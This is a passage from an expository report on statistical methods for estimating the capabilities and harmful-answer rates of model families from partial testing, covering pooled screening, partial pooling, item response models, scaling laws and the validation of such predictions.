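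*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) takes the idea further by choosing the questions as it goes. It used results for about 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with the older half as the historical record and the newer half as the models to test. In one case, on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, 1,500 questions gave the same precision as 7,515 chosen uniformly at random. Both methods can support a claim about a named model's average score, but only if that model has answered some of the questions itself.

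Both also depend on the evaluator controlling which answers are missing, which is rarely the case with public scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found them for 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs. Those scores are not a random sample, and developers have an obvious reason to publish their better results.

Answers can also go missing for reasons related to the result. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals, slow connections and usage limits among the causes of empty responses. Its estimates became less accurate as the share of missing responses rose towards 80%. In a safety test, a refusal is a harmless answer, so an evaluator who discards refusals as missing data will overstate the harmful-answer rate, most of all for the members that refuse most.

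### Pooled blood samples

Robert Dorfman proposed group testing in 1943 to screen soldiers for syphilis. The laboratory mixes $k$ blood samples and tests the mixture. If the result is negative, none of the $k$ people has syphilis and no further tests are needed. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each person's blood separately.

Every group needs one test, and a positive group needs $k$ more. If each person has probability $p$ of infection, independently of the others, the whole group is healthy with probability $(1-p)^k$ and positive otherwise. The expected number of tests per group is therefore $1 + k\,[1-(1-p)^k]$, a formula that Landolfi and Lall (2023), in *Optimal Dorfman Group Testing for Symmetric Distributions*, state in a more general form. Dividing by $k$ gives the cost per person:

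$$\frac{1}{k} + 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 1% and $k$ = 11, this is 0.091 + 0.105, or about 0.20 tests per person. A thousand soldiers need roughly 200 tests instead of 1,000, and the laboratory still learns each soldier's status, so with a perfect test the scheme supports all three kinds of claim.

Pooling saves fewer tests as infection becomes more common, because more groups test positive. Dorfman's scheme saves none once about 31% of people are infected, even with groups of three, the best size at that rate. *Group testing for overlapping communities* (Nikolopoulos, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues, 2020) puts the limit for more elaborate schemes at 38%, above which pooling uses no fewer tests than individual testing unless the laboratory accepts a high error rate.

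These limits assume that infections are independent. If infected people end up in the same pools, for instance because a laboratory pools by household, fewer pools test positive. With pools of 11, ten infected people among 1,000 would lead to 110 retests if each were in a different pool, but only 11 if they were all in one. *Statistical Modeling for Practical Pooled Testing During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Comess, Wang and colleagues, 2021) estimates that such clustering can improve efficiency by up to 90%.

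### Why models don't pool like blood

A low average score does not clear a whole family of models the way a negative pooled blood test clears a whole group. The pooled test turns positive if any one sample is infected, so it computes a logical OR, which is the maximum of the individual results. An average dilutes one bad result. In Case 2 of the invented five-member family, the mean was 2% even though one member had a rate of 9%.

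Dilution is also a problem in pooled blood testing. Comess and colleagues note that mixing samples dilutes the virus in a positive one, so the test may miss it. But a sensitive test can still detect a small amount of virus, and healthy samples contain none. Ordinary adapters, however, have harmful-answer rates above zero, so a modest rise in the average could come from one bad adapter or from slightly higher rates in all of them. Averaging also doesn't save any tests, because it requires measuring every member's rate first.

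Merging the weights of eleven adapters, for example, would produce a single model to test, but that model is a new member of the family with its own harmful-answer rate. A plain average of the weights includes only an eleventh of each adapter's change to the base model, which may be too little for the dangerous behaviour to appear. A test that found no harmful answers from the merged model would therefore not show that any of the adapters is safe.

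An evaluator could get a true OR by sending each request to all eleven adapters and counting the group as positive if any of them complies. Every adapter would still have to answer, but grading could take less work. A judge could read the eleven answers together and reread them one by one only if something looked harmful. If 1% of answers are harmful and they occur independently, this takes about 0.20 gradings per answer, by the same formula as for the soldiers. However, a batch takes longer to read than a single answer, and the dilution problem returns if the judge overlooks one harmful answer among ten refusals.

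### A cheap test for all, a full test for some

Dorfman's scheme is an example of two-stage screening, in which everyone takes a test that uses few resources and the result decides who takes one that uses more. For models, the first test can be a short version of the full test instead of a pooled test.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 adapters fulfil 10% of harmful requests and the other 980 fulfil 1%. The full test has 1,000 requests, which is enough to tell the two kinds apart. The evaluator first gives every adapter a few random requests, then runs the full test on any adapter that produces a harmful answer.

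| Requests in the cheap test | Adapters sent to the full test | Total requests | Bad adapters missed, out of 20 | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 117,000 | 7.0 | over 99% |
| 20 | 196 | 216,000 | 2.4 | 93% |
| 50 | 407 | 457,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| No cheap test | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0% |

The figures are averages. With 20 requests the evaluator avoids almost four-fifths of the testing and finds most of the bad adapters, but an every-member claim would be false 93% of the time. With 50 requests it would be false about 10% of the time, and the saving falls to just over half. Screening does not weaken a named-member claim about an adapter that reaches the full test. For an adapter that passed the screening test, the claim's reliability is limited by that test's miss rate, the share of bad adapters it lets through.

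At 20 requests, the miss rate is 12%. That would meet the US Food and Drug Administration's guideline for pooled COVID-19 tests, which Comess and colleagues say requires the procedure to catch at least 85% of infections. Whether 12% is low enough for models depends on how much harm the two or three missed adapters could do.

The table also assumes that the shorter test draws its requests at random from the same source as the full one. A fixed list of 50 simple requests could miss close to 100% of the adapters that comply only when a request is framed as fiction. Repeating the list would not help, and the evaluator could not detect the problem from the results.

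To check, the evaluator has to run the full test on some adapters that passed the shorter one. In the 20-request version, about 804 adapters pass. If 59 of these, picked at random, all pass the full test, the zero-failure bound still allows up to 5% of the 804, or about 40 adapters, to be bad. Lowering the bound to 1%, or about 8 adapters, takes 299 passes and no failures. That requires 299,000 requests, more than the 216,000 used for the whole screening.

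## Predicting an untested model from its relatives

A statistical model can use the relatives' results to predict the score of one untested member, with a range around the prediction, whereas a random sample only lets the evaluator bound the share of bad members. But the evaluator has to assume something about how members vary, for instance that their true scores follow a bell-shaped curve or rise steadily with the computing power used in training.

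### Partial pooling

The simplest model of this kind treats each member's true score as a random draw from a normal distribution around the family mean, with standard deviation $\tau$, the within-family spread. A test of $n$ items adds noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the result on one item.

Partial pooling, which also produced the best estimates for the basketball players, mixes the member's own noisy result with the family mean:

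$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{own score} + (1-w) \times \text{family mean}$$

The noise in the member's own result adds $w^2\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error of this estimate, and the member's distance from the family mean adds $(1-w)^2\tau^2$. The sum is smallest when $w\sigma^2/n = (1-w)\tau^2$, which gives

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Suppose a family averages 60% on a maths benchmark, with a within-family standard deviation $\tau$ of 4 points, and a new member solves 50 of 100 items. For a model that solves 60% of items, the result on one item has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the standard error over 100 items is about 4.9 points. The weight $w$ on the new member's own score is 16/(16 + 24) = 0.4, and the estimate is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 56%. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of $\tau\sqrt{1-w}$, or 3.1 points.

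For an untested relative, $n$ is zero, so the weight is also zero. Its estimated score is the family mean, 60%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Its true score has a 95% chance of lying between about 52% and 68%.

| Items answered | Weight on own score | Estimate if the member solves half of them | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 0.06 | 59.4% | 3.9 points |
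| 100 | 0.40 | 56.0% | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 51.3% | 1.4 points |

These figures assume that the evaluator knows the family's mean and spread exactly. If the evaluator estimates both from five thoroughly tested members, the 95% range for an untested relative widens to about 48% to 72%. With only two such members, the range runs from below 0% to above 100%, so it rules out no possible score.

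Partial pooling also pulls truly unusual members towards the mean. Suppose the new member is a fine-tune for role-play that has lost much of its skill at maths, and its true score is 40%. After a test of 100 items, its estimate will be about 52% on average, 12 points too high. If nobody tests it, the prediction is 60%, and under the assumed curve the chance of a true score of 40% or lower is less than one in three million.

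The method reduces the average error across the family, but not the error for every member. In this example, with each member tested on 100 items, the pooled estimate is more accurate than the member's own score when the true score is within about 7.5 points of the mean. If true scores are normally distributed, about 94% of members fall in that range. For the other 6%, the evaluator would do better to use the member's own score alone.

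The effect can be severe for harmful answers. In the earlier example, 1,000 adapters have a mean harmful-answer rate of 2% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each answers five requests. The weight on an adapter's own result is only 0.09, so an adapter that fulfils half of all harmful requests would get an estimate of about 6.5% on average, or 2% if nobody tested it. The family average would still be about right, but a claim about that particular adapter would be badly wrong.

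### Item response models

Percentages are hard to pool when models have taken different tests, because 60% on an easy test means less than 60% on a hard one. Item response models, which come from educational testing, replace the percentage with a latent ability, an unobserved quantity inferred from results on many items. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that model $m$ solves item $i$ is

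$$P_{m,i} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(\theta_m - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $\alpha_i$ is its discrimination, which controls how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of solving the item. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when $\alpha_i$ = 1 and 95% when $\alpha_i$ = 3. The evaluator estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of results, which can have gaps as long as enough models share items.

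An evaluator can also pool abilities within families. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for 13 recent models from four providers: three Claude, three Gemini, five GPT and two GLM. The models worked as agents in the editor of the game platform Roblox on 84 tasks, such as setting every light in a school to start switched on. Each model attempted each task 16 times, and automatic checks decided whether the result was correct.

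The analysis splits each model's ability into a part that it shares with its provider's other models and a part of its own:

$$\theta_m = \sqrt{\rho}\;\phi_f + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\tilde\theta_m$$

The provider's part, $\phi_f$, and the model's own part, $\tilde\theta_m$, both come from normal distributions with a variance of 1. Before fitting, every value of the share $\rho$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After fitting the statistical model, Turkel and colleagues calculated that 0.792 of the variance in the 13 abilities lay between providers, with an interval from 0.707 to 0.871.

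The provider level in the equation might have created this pattern, but refitting the equation without it still gave 0.762. Shuffling the provider labels at random lowered the share to 0.247. This is close to what chance predicts, since sorting 13 models into four arbitrary groups puts an average of 3/12 of the variance between the groups.

The result is good evidence that these 13 models resemble others from the same provider on these tasks, but weak evidence about providers in general, because the study included only four. The interval reflects uncertainty about the 13 models' abilities, not about which providers happened to be in the study. If the four were a random sample of providers, the standard analysis-of-variance formula would give an interval for the between-provider share from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Turkel and colleagues also set some run-time options, such as the limit on output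 length, separately for each provider, so the provider effect includes any effect of those options. They describe the fit as a diagnostic rather than a precise measurement.

Even when the provider accounts for 79% of the variance, knowing it still leaves 46% of the standard deviation, which is considerable uncertainty about one model. Some families also vary more than others. The three Gemini models solved between 50.6% and 51.6% of tasks, and the five GPT models between 40.0% and 47.3%. The equation assumes the same within-family spread for every provider, which would make the predicted range too wide for Gemini and too narrow for GPT.

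Describing each model by a single ability can also hide differences between models with the same average. The best five models were within 1.1 points of one another. If a task counts as solved when a model succeeds in most of its attempts, 58 tasks were solved by at least one of the five, but only 27 were solved by all five. In simulations of five identical models, those numbers were typically 47 and 37. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of the 13 models on tasks that required writing scripts and eighth on tasks that only required changing the game scene. An evaluator needs more than one ability per model to predict results like these.

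### Observational scaling laws

Models in a family often differ in ways known before testing, such as how much computation went into training them. This training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and a common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A scaling law is a formula that relates performance to quantities such as training compute. Researchers usually fit one to a single family, but most open families come in only three to five sizes, which is too few for reliable predictions.

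Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way to combine families. They assume that all models share a few latent abilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. With some of the symbols changed, their equations for model $m$ in family $f$ are

$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i \cdot S_m$$

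$$S_m \approx a_f + b_f \log C_m$$

$$\ln\frac{E_m}{1-E_m} \approx c + d \cdot S_m$$

$S_m$ is a short list of the model's abilities. In the first equation, these abilities determine the model's error rate $B_{i,m}$ on standard benchmark $i$. In the second, each ability depends on the model's training compute $C_m$ through a starting level $a_f$ and a slope $b_f$, which are shared by all models in the family. In the third, the abilities predict the model's error rate $E_m$ on some other task. The logarithm on the left keeps this prediction between 0 and 1.

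This example uses one ability and invented numbers. A family's two tested members were trained with 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs and have abilities of 1 and 2. With compute on a log scale, a straight line through these points gives an ability of 3 at 10²⁴ FLOPs. If accuracy on some task is 27% at ability 1 and 50% at ability 2, the third equation gives a predicted accuracy of 73% at ability 3, for a model that nobody has tested or perhaps even trained.

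Ruan and colleagues checked the first equation on 77 base models from 21 families, using eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, maths, programming and similar skills. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most across models. The first combination, roughly a general average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

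For the second equation, they plotted the first component against the logarithm of compute within each family. In families with a consistent training recipe, a straight line accounted for over 90% of the variation. Each family has only a few sizes, and a line fits three points of pure noise that well about one time in five, so a good fit in one family is weak evidence. The pattern held across many families, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a good fit to existing models doesn't show that the line continues to larger ones.

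In the main prediction test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the third equation to the 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then predicted the results of the other 30. They used four tasks on which earlier research had reported that ability appears suddenly as models grow: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level because too many of the weaker models were already close to perfect. Predictions from latent abilities were much more accurate than those from compute alone.

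They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B, and the predictions were again accurate. In a separate test on agent tasks, they predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude-2 from those of weaker models.

In all these tests, however, the models being predicted already had scores on the standard benchmarks. Their measured abilities went into the third equation, so the tests show that an evaluator can predict a model's score on one task from its scores on others. Predicting a completely untested member depends on the second equation, and the evidence for that equation is the fitted lines. The main test also split the models by strength rather than by family, so it does not show how well the method predicts a held-out family.

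None of the eight benchmarks measures harmful answers, and the main analysis left out models trained to follow instructions. A developer can change how often a model refuses dangerous requests without changing its training compute much, so there is little reason to expect the same lines to predict harmful-answer rates.

Evaluators studying a new task this way may not need to test every available model. When Ruan and colleagues studied the effect of prompting methods on maths, 12 of their 47 weaker models gave about the same predictions as all 47. They chose the 12 using a formula that favours informative combinations of families.

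### Sharing slopes between families

Giving every family its own lines uses up a lot of data. With three abilities, each family needs three starting levels and three slopes, and a family with one tested member cannot supply a slope at all. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, criticise the 2024 method for having too many coefficients, which they say leads to poor fit and weak predictions. In their version,

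$$S_m = u_f + b \cdot x_m$$

The list $x_m$ contains the logarithm of the model's size, the logarithm of its number of training tokens, and the product of the two. All families share the slopes $b$. Only the starting level $u_f$ differs between families, and the method treats it as a random draw from a normal distribution. This partially pools the families, so a family's estimated starting level stays close to the average unless the family has enough results to move it further away.

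Cai and colleagues applied this to 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. With fewer than two models per family on average, they almost had to share slopes across families. They chose four abilities and tied each to one benchmark, which makes the abilities easier to interpret. Mathematical ability rose more with training data (coefficient of 0.77) than with model size (0.43), while the reverse held for common-sense reasoning (0.38 for data and 0.84 for size). A single measure of compute would not show this difference, because models of very different sizes can use the same compute.

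The method also produces prediction intervals. To calculate one, the evaluator draws plausible values for the coefficients and for the family's starting level, simulates a score for the untested model, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the simulated scores form the interval, which therefore reflects both uncertainty about the family and scatter in the scores.

Cai and colleagues tested the intervals on about ten models whose smaller relatives were in the data, such as Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B. They left out relatives of the same size, so when they predicted the instruction-following version of Llama-3-70B, they removed the base version from the data. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the observed score. Most were narrow, but they were wide for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. Scores on these two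 benchmarks don't rise cleanly with size. The width comes mostly from scatter in the scores rather than imprecise coefficients, so data on more families would not narrow the intervals much.

This test comes closer than the 2024 one to supporting a claim about a specific untested model, because the method used none of that model's own results. But the test covered only ten models, and their intervals are not independent, because an error in a family's estimated starting level can make the predictions for several benchmarks fail together. The method also assumes that the remaining errors of related models are independent once their abilities are known, which should be checked against leaderboard data.

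Using the same slopes for every family is also an assumption. Cai and colleagues suggest letting them vary by family in future work, because a base model and its further-trained version may gain different amounts from extra size or data.

The method's biggest limitation for families of open models is that it cannot predict a fine-tune from its base model, although it can predict a larger model from smaller ones made in the same way. Cai and colleagues count Llama 3 and its instruction-following version as separate families because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. A new fine-tune of Llama 3 would therefore be a family with no tested members, and the method would give it the prediction for an average family of that size.

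### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Even well-known models have usually been tested on only some of the available benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, still puts them on one scale. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them. If one model has been tested on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C, their results on B make it possible to compare the difficulty of all three.

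The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is an item response model in which a whole benchmark takes the place of an item:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

In this formula, $C_m$ now stands for the model's capability (its ECI) instead of its compute, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

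| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model tested only on WeirdML that scored 59% would therefore seem to have an ECI of 150, and its expected score on ARC-AGI would be 72%. But if luck had added 10 points to its WeirdML score, its ECI would be about 145 and its expected ARC-AGI score only 48%. One benchmark with a shallow slope is not enough to estimate a model's ECI. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores close to 0% or 100% are little help in estimating how far a model is below or above the benchmark's difficulty.

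The index now uses Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with initial assumptions to give a probability distribution for each unknown. A model's published ECI is the mean of its distribution, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

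The interval for the ECI covers only the uncertainty about the ECI itself. A prediction interval for a missing benchmark score also has to include the scatter of actual scores around the curve, which Epoch estimates for each benchmark. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points where the expected score is 50%, Epoch's formula gives a standard deviation of 6 points where it is 90%.

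Epoch makes no assumptions about how capability depends on a model's developer, compute or release date. Its index therefore doesn't shift an unusual model's estimate towards those of its relatives, but it also can't use their results to give a new member of a well-known family a useful estimate before that model has scores of its own. The index can support claims about how a partly tested model would do on other benchmarks, but not claims about an untested model.

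The prediction also depends on a single ability scale being enough. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, an outside reconstruction of the index, points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single difficulty suits both. It gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The same problem could arise among AI models if some benchmarks contain questions that favour a particular family, and a narrow credible interval would not reveal it.

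### Guidance from government institutes

Two government bodies have published methods that use the same statistical ideas. *HiBayES*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a framework and software package for evaluation data with several levels, such as repeated attempts at a question, questions within a subject, and several models taking the same test. Evaluators often just compare averages, which hides this structure. The hierarchical approach partially pools results at each level and helps most with small samples, which are common in tests of agents because getting a model to solve a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

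The institute analysed four models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. The models tended to solve a task either every time or never. A standard binomial model fitted this pattern poorly because it assumes a fixed chance of success for tasks of the same kind, and a version that let the chance vary fitted better. Using that version, the institute found that more reasoning effort improved the results of some models but not all. An evaluator who applied the same correction for high effort to every model would therefore misjudge some of them.

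NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its generalised accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, because estimates of generalised accuracy must allow for chance in which questions the benchmark includes. NIST estimated generalised accuracy with a mixed model, which treats the difficulty of each question as a random draw from a distribution. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the mixed model gave similar estimates to simple averaging but narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

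Generalised accuracy, like a PAC-Bayes bound, does not extend to untested models. An evaluator can add a family level to this kind of analysis, as Turkel and colleagues did, but asking the models more questions will not make up for having tested only four families.

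## How such predictions and aggregate scores are validated

An evaluator can check a prediction method by hiding some known results, predicting them from the rest and comparing the two. How much a good match proves depends on which results the evaluator hid. Filling in a few missing answers for a model that has already answered hundreds of questions is easy. A method that does this well may still fail to predict the scores of a model from an unfamiliar developer, which is much harder.

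### Four checks of increasing strictness

The least demanding check tests known members on new items. Suppose 50 fine-tunes have each answered 900 questions, and the evaluator predicts their scores on another 100 from the same source. Accurate predictions would support claims about individual fine-tunes among those 50 on similar questions, but not about any other fine-tune.

In a stricter check, the evaluator removes some models completely and leaves their relatives in the data, as Cai and colleagues did with Llama-3-70B. Accurate predictions for the removed models show that relatives carry information about a new member of the same family, as long as the new member resembles the removed ones. If every removed model was fine-tuned for programming, the result is a poor guide to a model fine-tuned for role-play. Near-identical copies left in the data can make this check too easy, so it is safer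 to remove relatives of the same size as well.

In a held-out-family test, the evaluator removes every member of a family from the data, so the method has to rely on patterns learned from other families, such as which questions are hard. Passing the test shows that these patterns carry over to families outside the data. An evaluator needs to know this when a new developer publishes its first models.

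The strictest check is to fix the method, wait for new models to be released, and then test it on them. Nobody can have adjusted the method, even unconsciously, to fit results that did not exist yet. The new models also reflect any changes developers have since made to training. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them on newer models four months later. Passing such a test shows that the method kept working through whatever changed in that particular period.

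In all but the mildest check, the number of the held-out model's own results used in the prediction also matters. Ruan and colleagues, for example, used the newer models' scores on standard benchmarks.

### Measures of success

Suppose a family has 100 members, and the limit on the harmful-answer rate is 5%. The rates of 97 members are spread evenly from 0% to 4%, and the other three members each have a rate of 22%. A method overestimates the rate of each of the 97 by 0.4 percentage points. It predicts 2% for the other three because nothing in its data distinguishes them from ordinary members.

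| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 point |
| Root-mean-square error | 3.5 points |
| Kendall's τ (rank agreement) | 0.93 |
| Coverage of "95%" intervals, each ±1 point | 97% |
| Over-limit members found | 0 of 3 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and truth. If 97 predictions are off by 0.4 points and 3 are off by 20, it is (97 × 0.4 + 3 × 20)/100, or about 1 point. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared distance, which gives large errors more weight. Here it is about 3.5 points, which better reflects the three large errors, but moderate errors across the whole family could produce the same value.

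Kendall's τ compares the predicted and true order of every pair of members. The share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2, so τ is 1 when every pair is in the right order and 0 when half are wrong. A hundred members form 4,950 pairs, of which only 291 contain one of the three bad members and one of the other 97. Even if the method had ranked the bad members as the three safest in the family, τ would be about 0.88 if all other pairs were in the right order.

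Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. Here it is 97%, above the nominal 95%, but the three intervals that miss are those for the three dangerous members. Intervals with 95% coverage miss five members in a hundred, and those five can be the ones that matter most. Estimating coverage also takes many test cases. If ten independent intervals all contain the true score, the real coverage could still be as low as 74% under the zero-failure bound from random sampling.

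When a claim covers every member, the measure that matters is the share of over-limit members the method finds. The evaluator also has to report how many members the method flagged, because in this example flagging all 100 would find all three that are over the limit. To catch all three, the evaluator would have to flag every member with a predicted rate of 2% or more, which is about 61 members.

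The share of bad members that a method finds is the hardest measure to validate, because bad members are rare. If a method finds three out of three, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%. To lower that bound to 5%, the method would have to find 59 out of 59. If 3% of members are bad, the evaluator would have to test about 2,000 members in full to collect 59 bad ones.

### A test with whole families held out

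*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) compares methods for estimating a model's full benchmark score from a small share of the questions. The methods learn from source models that have answered every question. The best method starts with the question whose answers reveal most about the full score, then adds questions that are informative but do not duplicate those already chosen. A regression then estimates a new model's full score from its answers to those questions. It can use pairs of questions as well as single ones, and it penalises large weights to avoid fitting noise.

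The family test used the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 30 source models and a tenth of each benchmark's questions. In the ordinary split, source and test models came from the same pool, so a test model could have relatives among the sources. The stricter split was run five times, each time with one family removed from the sources and its members' scores predicted. The families were Qwen (58 or 59 models, depending on the benchmark), Google (20), IBM Granite (19), Meta (20) and 01.AI (19).

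They also split the models by strength, choosing the source models from the weaker half of the pool and testing on the strongest 30%. The table gives root-mean-square errors in points, averaged over six benchmarks, or seven for the split by strength.

| Method | Ordinary split | Family held out | Strongest models held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in the ordinary split | 1.90 | 1.92 | 11.36 |
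| Plain average of a random tenth of the questions | 3.51 | 3.34 | 3.82 |
| Random tenth, with predictions corrected for bias | 3.04 | 3.06 | 3.57 |

Holding out a family barely changed the best method's results. Its error rose by 0.02 points, far less than the uncertainty of about 0.18, and Kendall's τ fell from 0.81 to 0.80. The plain average uses only the model's own answers, so the gap between its error of 3.34 points and the best method's 1.92 is roughly what the method gained by choosing its questions well and learning from other developers' models. Much of what makes a question informative must therefore apply across models from different developers.

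But every held-out model had answered a tenth of the questions, and the formula can't make a prediction without those answers. The result therefore supports claims about a particular named model from a new family only if that model has been lightly tested. The families may also not have been fully separated. Their labels, such as "meta-llama" and "ibm-granite", look like the names of developers' accounts. If they are, a fine-tuned Llama model that someone else uploaded could have stayed among the sources.

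The split by strength reduced accuracy far more. It is a rough stand-in for later releases, which tend to be stronger than earlier models. The best method's error rose to about three times that of the plain average, and it was still 8.58 points when the sources came from the weaker 70%. The method favours questions of medium difficulty for the source models, and Bowyer and colleagues warn that a much stronger model may get all of them right. The formula then cannot measure how much stronger the model is. The bias-corrected method held up because it fits a new formula to each model's own answers and then corrects the estimate much as Fisch and colleagues do.

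An evaluator who validates a method on today's models, even with whole families held out, could therefore still get large errors on next year's.

### Items that favour one family

Even a perfect prediction of a benchmark score can mislead if the benchmark suits some families better than others. An item shows differential item functioning when two groups of test-takers with the same ability have different chances of solving it. If 5 of a benchmark's 100 items favour family P over family Q by 40 percentage points, P's members will score 2 points higher on average than equally able members of Q. Testing more members reduces random error in the family averages but does not remove this gap, because the same items favour every member of P.

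Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for this effect in five benchmarks, each with answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models. They sorted models into five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) by name, then estimated the probability that model $m$ from family $f$ solves item $i$ as

$$P_{i,m} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta_{i,m} + b_i + \delta_{i,f})}}$$

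Here $\eta_{i,m}$ reflects how well the model's abilities fit the item, $b_i$ is how easy the item is, and $\delta_{i,f}$ is any remaining advantage the model's family has on it. The gap between the highest and lowest $\delta$ for an item measures its DIF. The researchers kept the half of the items with the smallest gaps, chosen and weighted to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again. To avoid choosing items that happened to suit particular models, they split the accounts that uploaded the models into two halves, chose items using models from one half, and ranked the models from the other.

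A shorter test changes some rankings by chance, so researchers repeated the ranking with 1,000 random sets of items of the same length and mix. They focused on near ties, meaning pairs of models that came from different families and accounts and had full scores within one point of each other.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Order reversed with low-DIF items | Order reversed with random items (median) |
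|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

In four of the five benchmarks, scoring models only on items with low differential item functioning (DIF) reversed the order of many more nearly tied models than scoring them on random items did. MMLU and MMLU-Pro share content, so they are not fully independent confirmations. The overall rankings barely changed, with Kendall's τ between 0.90 and 0.95. A buyer comparing models from different families can therefore trust a ten-point lead, but a half-point lead may depend on which questions the benchmark includes.

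Family differences account for only part of the reversals. When two models from the same family were nearly tied, their order also reversed more often than with random items, by about 10 points in the same four benchmarks. For pairs from different families, the excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so the result does not show that published scores favor Qwen or any other family.

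The cause is also unclear. Two language models labelled the content of 250 high-DIF items and 250 matched controls, and none of the ten main content features reliably distinguished the two sets. Some of the apparent DIF may be a real difference in skill that the ability term did not capture. When Zheng and Yang estimated ability with a different statistical method, the excess shrank to between 7.5 and 23.1 points. They do not claim that the low-DIF items make a better test.

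### What leaderboard scores measure

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined it using the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and parsing logical formulas. Researchers who look for latent abilities in such scores usually find one dominant general ability that closely tracks the number of weights in each model. Kearns suspected that this "ability" was largely a stand-in for size.

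He therefore built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence the scores. Each kind of task also has its own error term, which can account for oddities such as an unusual answer format. Ruan and colleagues' principal component analysis has no such term, so these oddities can end up in the ability estimates. Kearns reports that his model fitted the data better than a standard latent-ability model after accounting for complexity, and that the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method.

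If model size mostly determines scores, a family's average depends heavily on which sizes its developer releases. Suppose small, medium and large models score 40%, 60% and 80%, whoever makes them. A developer that releases all three gets a family average of 60%, while one that releases only the medium and large models gets 70%, even though its models are no better at any given size.

An ability that rises with model size can still be real, however, since larger models may be more capable. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, also found a general factor that rises with size on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and they treat it as real because it stayed stable when they changed which items they analysed. Both views are compatible with the size example. A buyer choosing among models of the same size needs to know how they differ in ways that size doesn't explain, and the family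 average does not show that.

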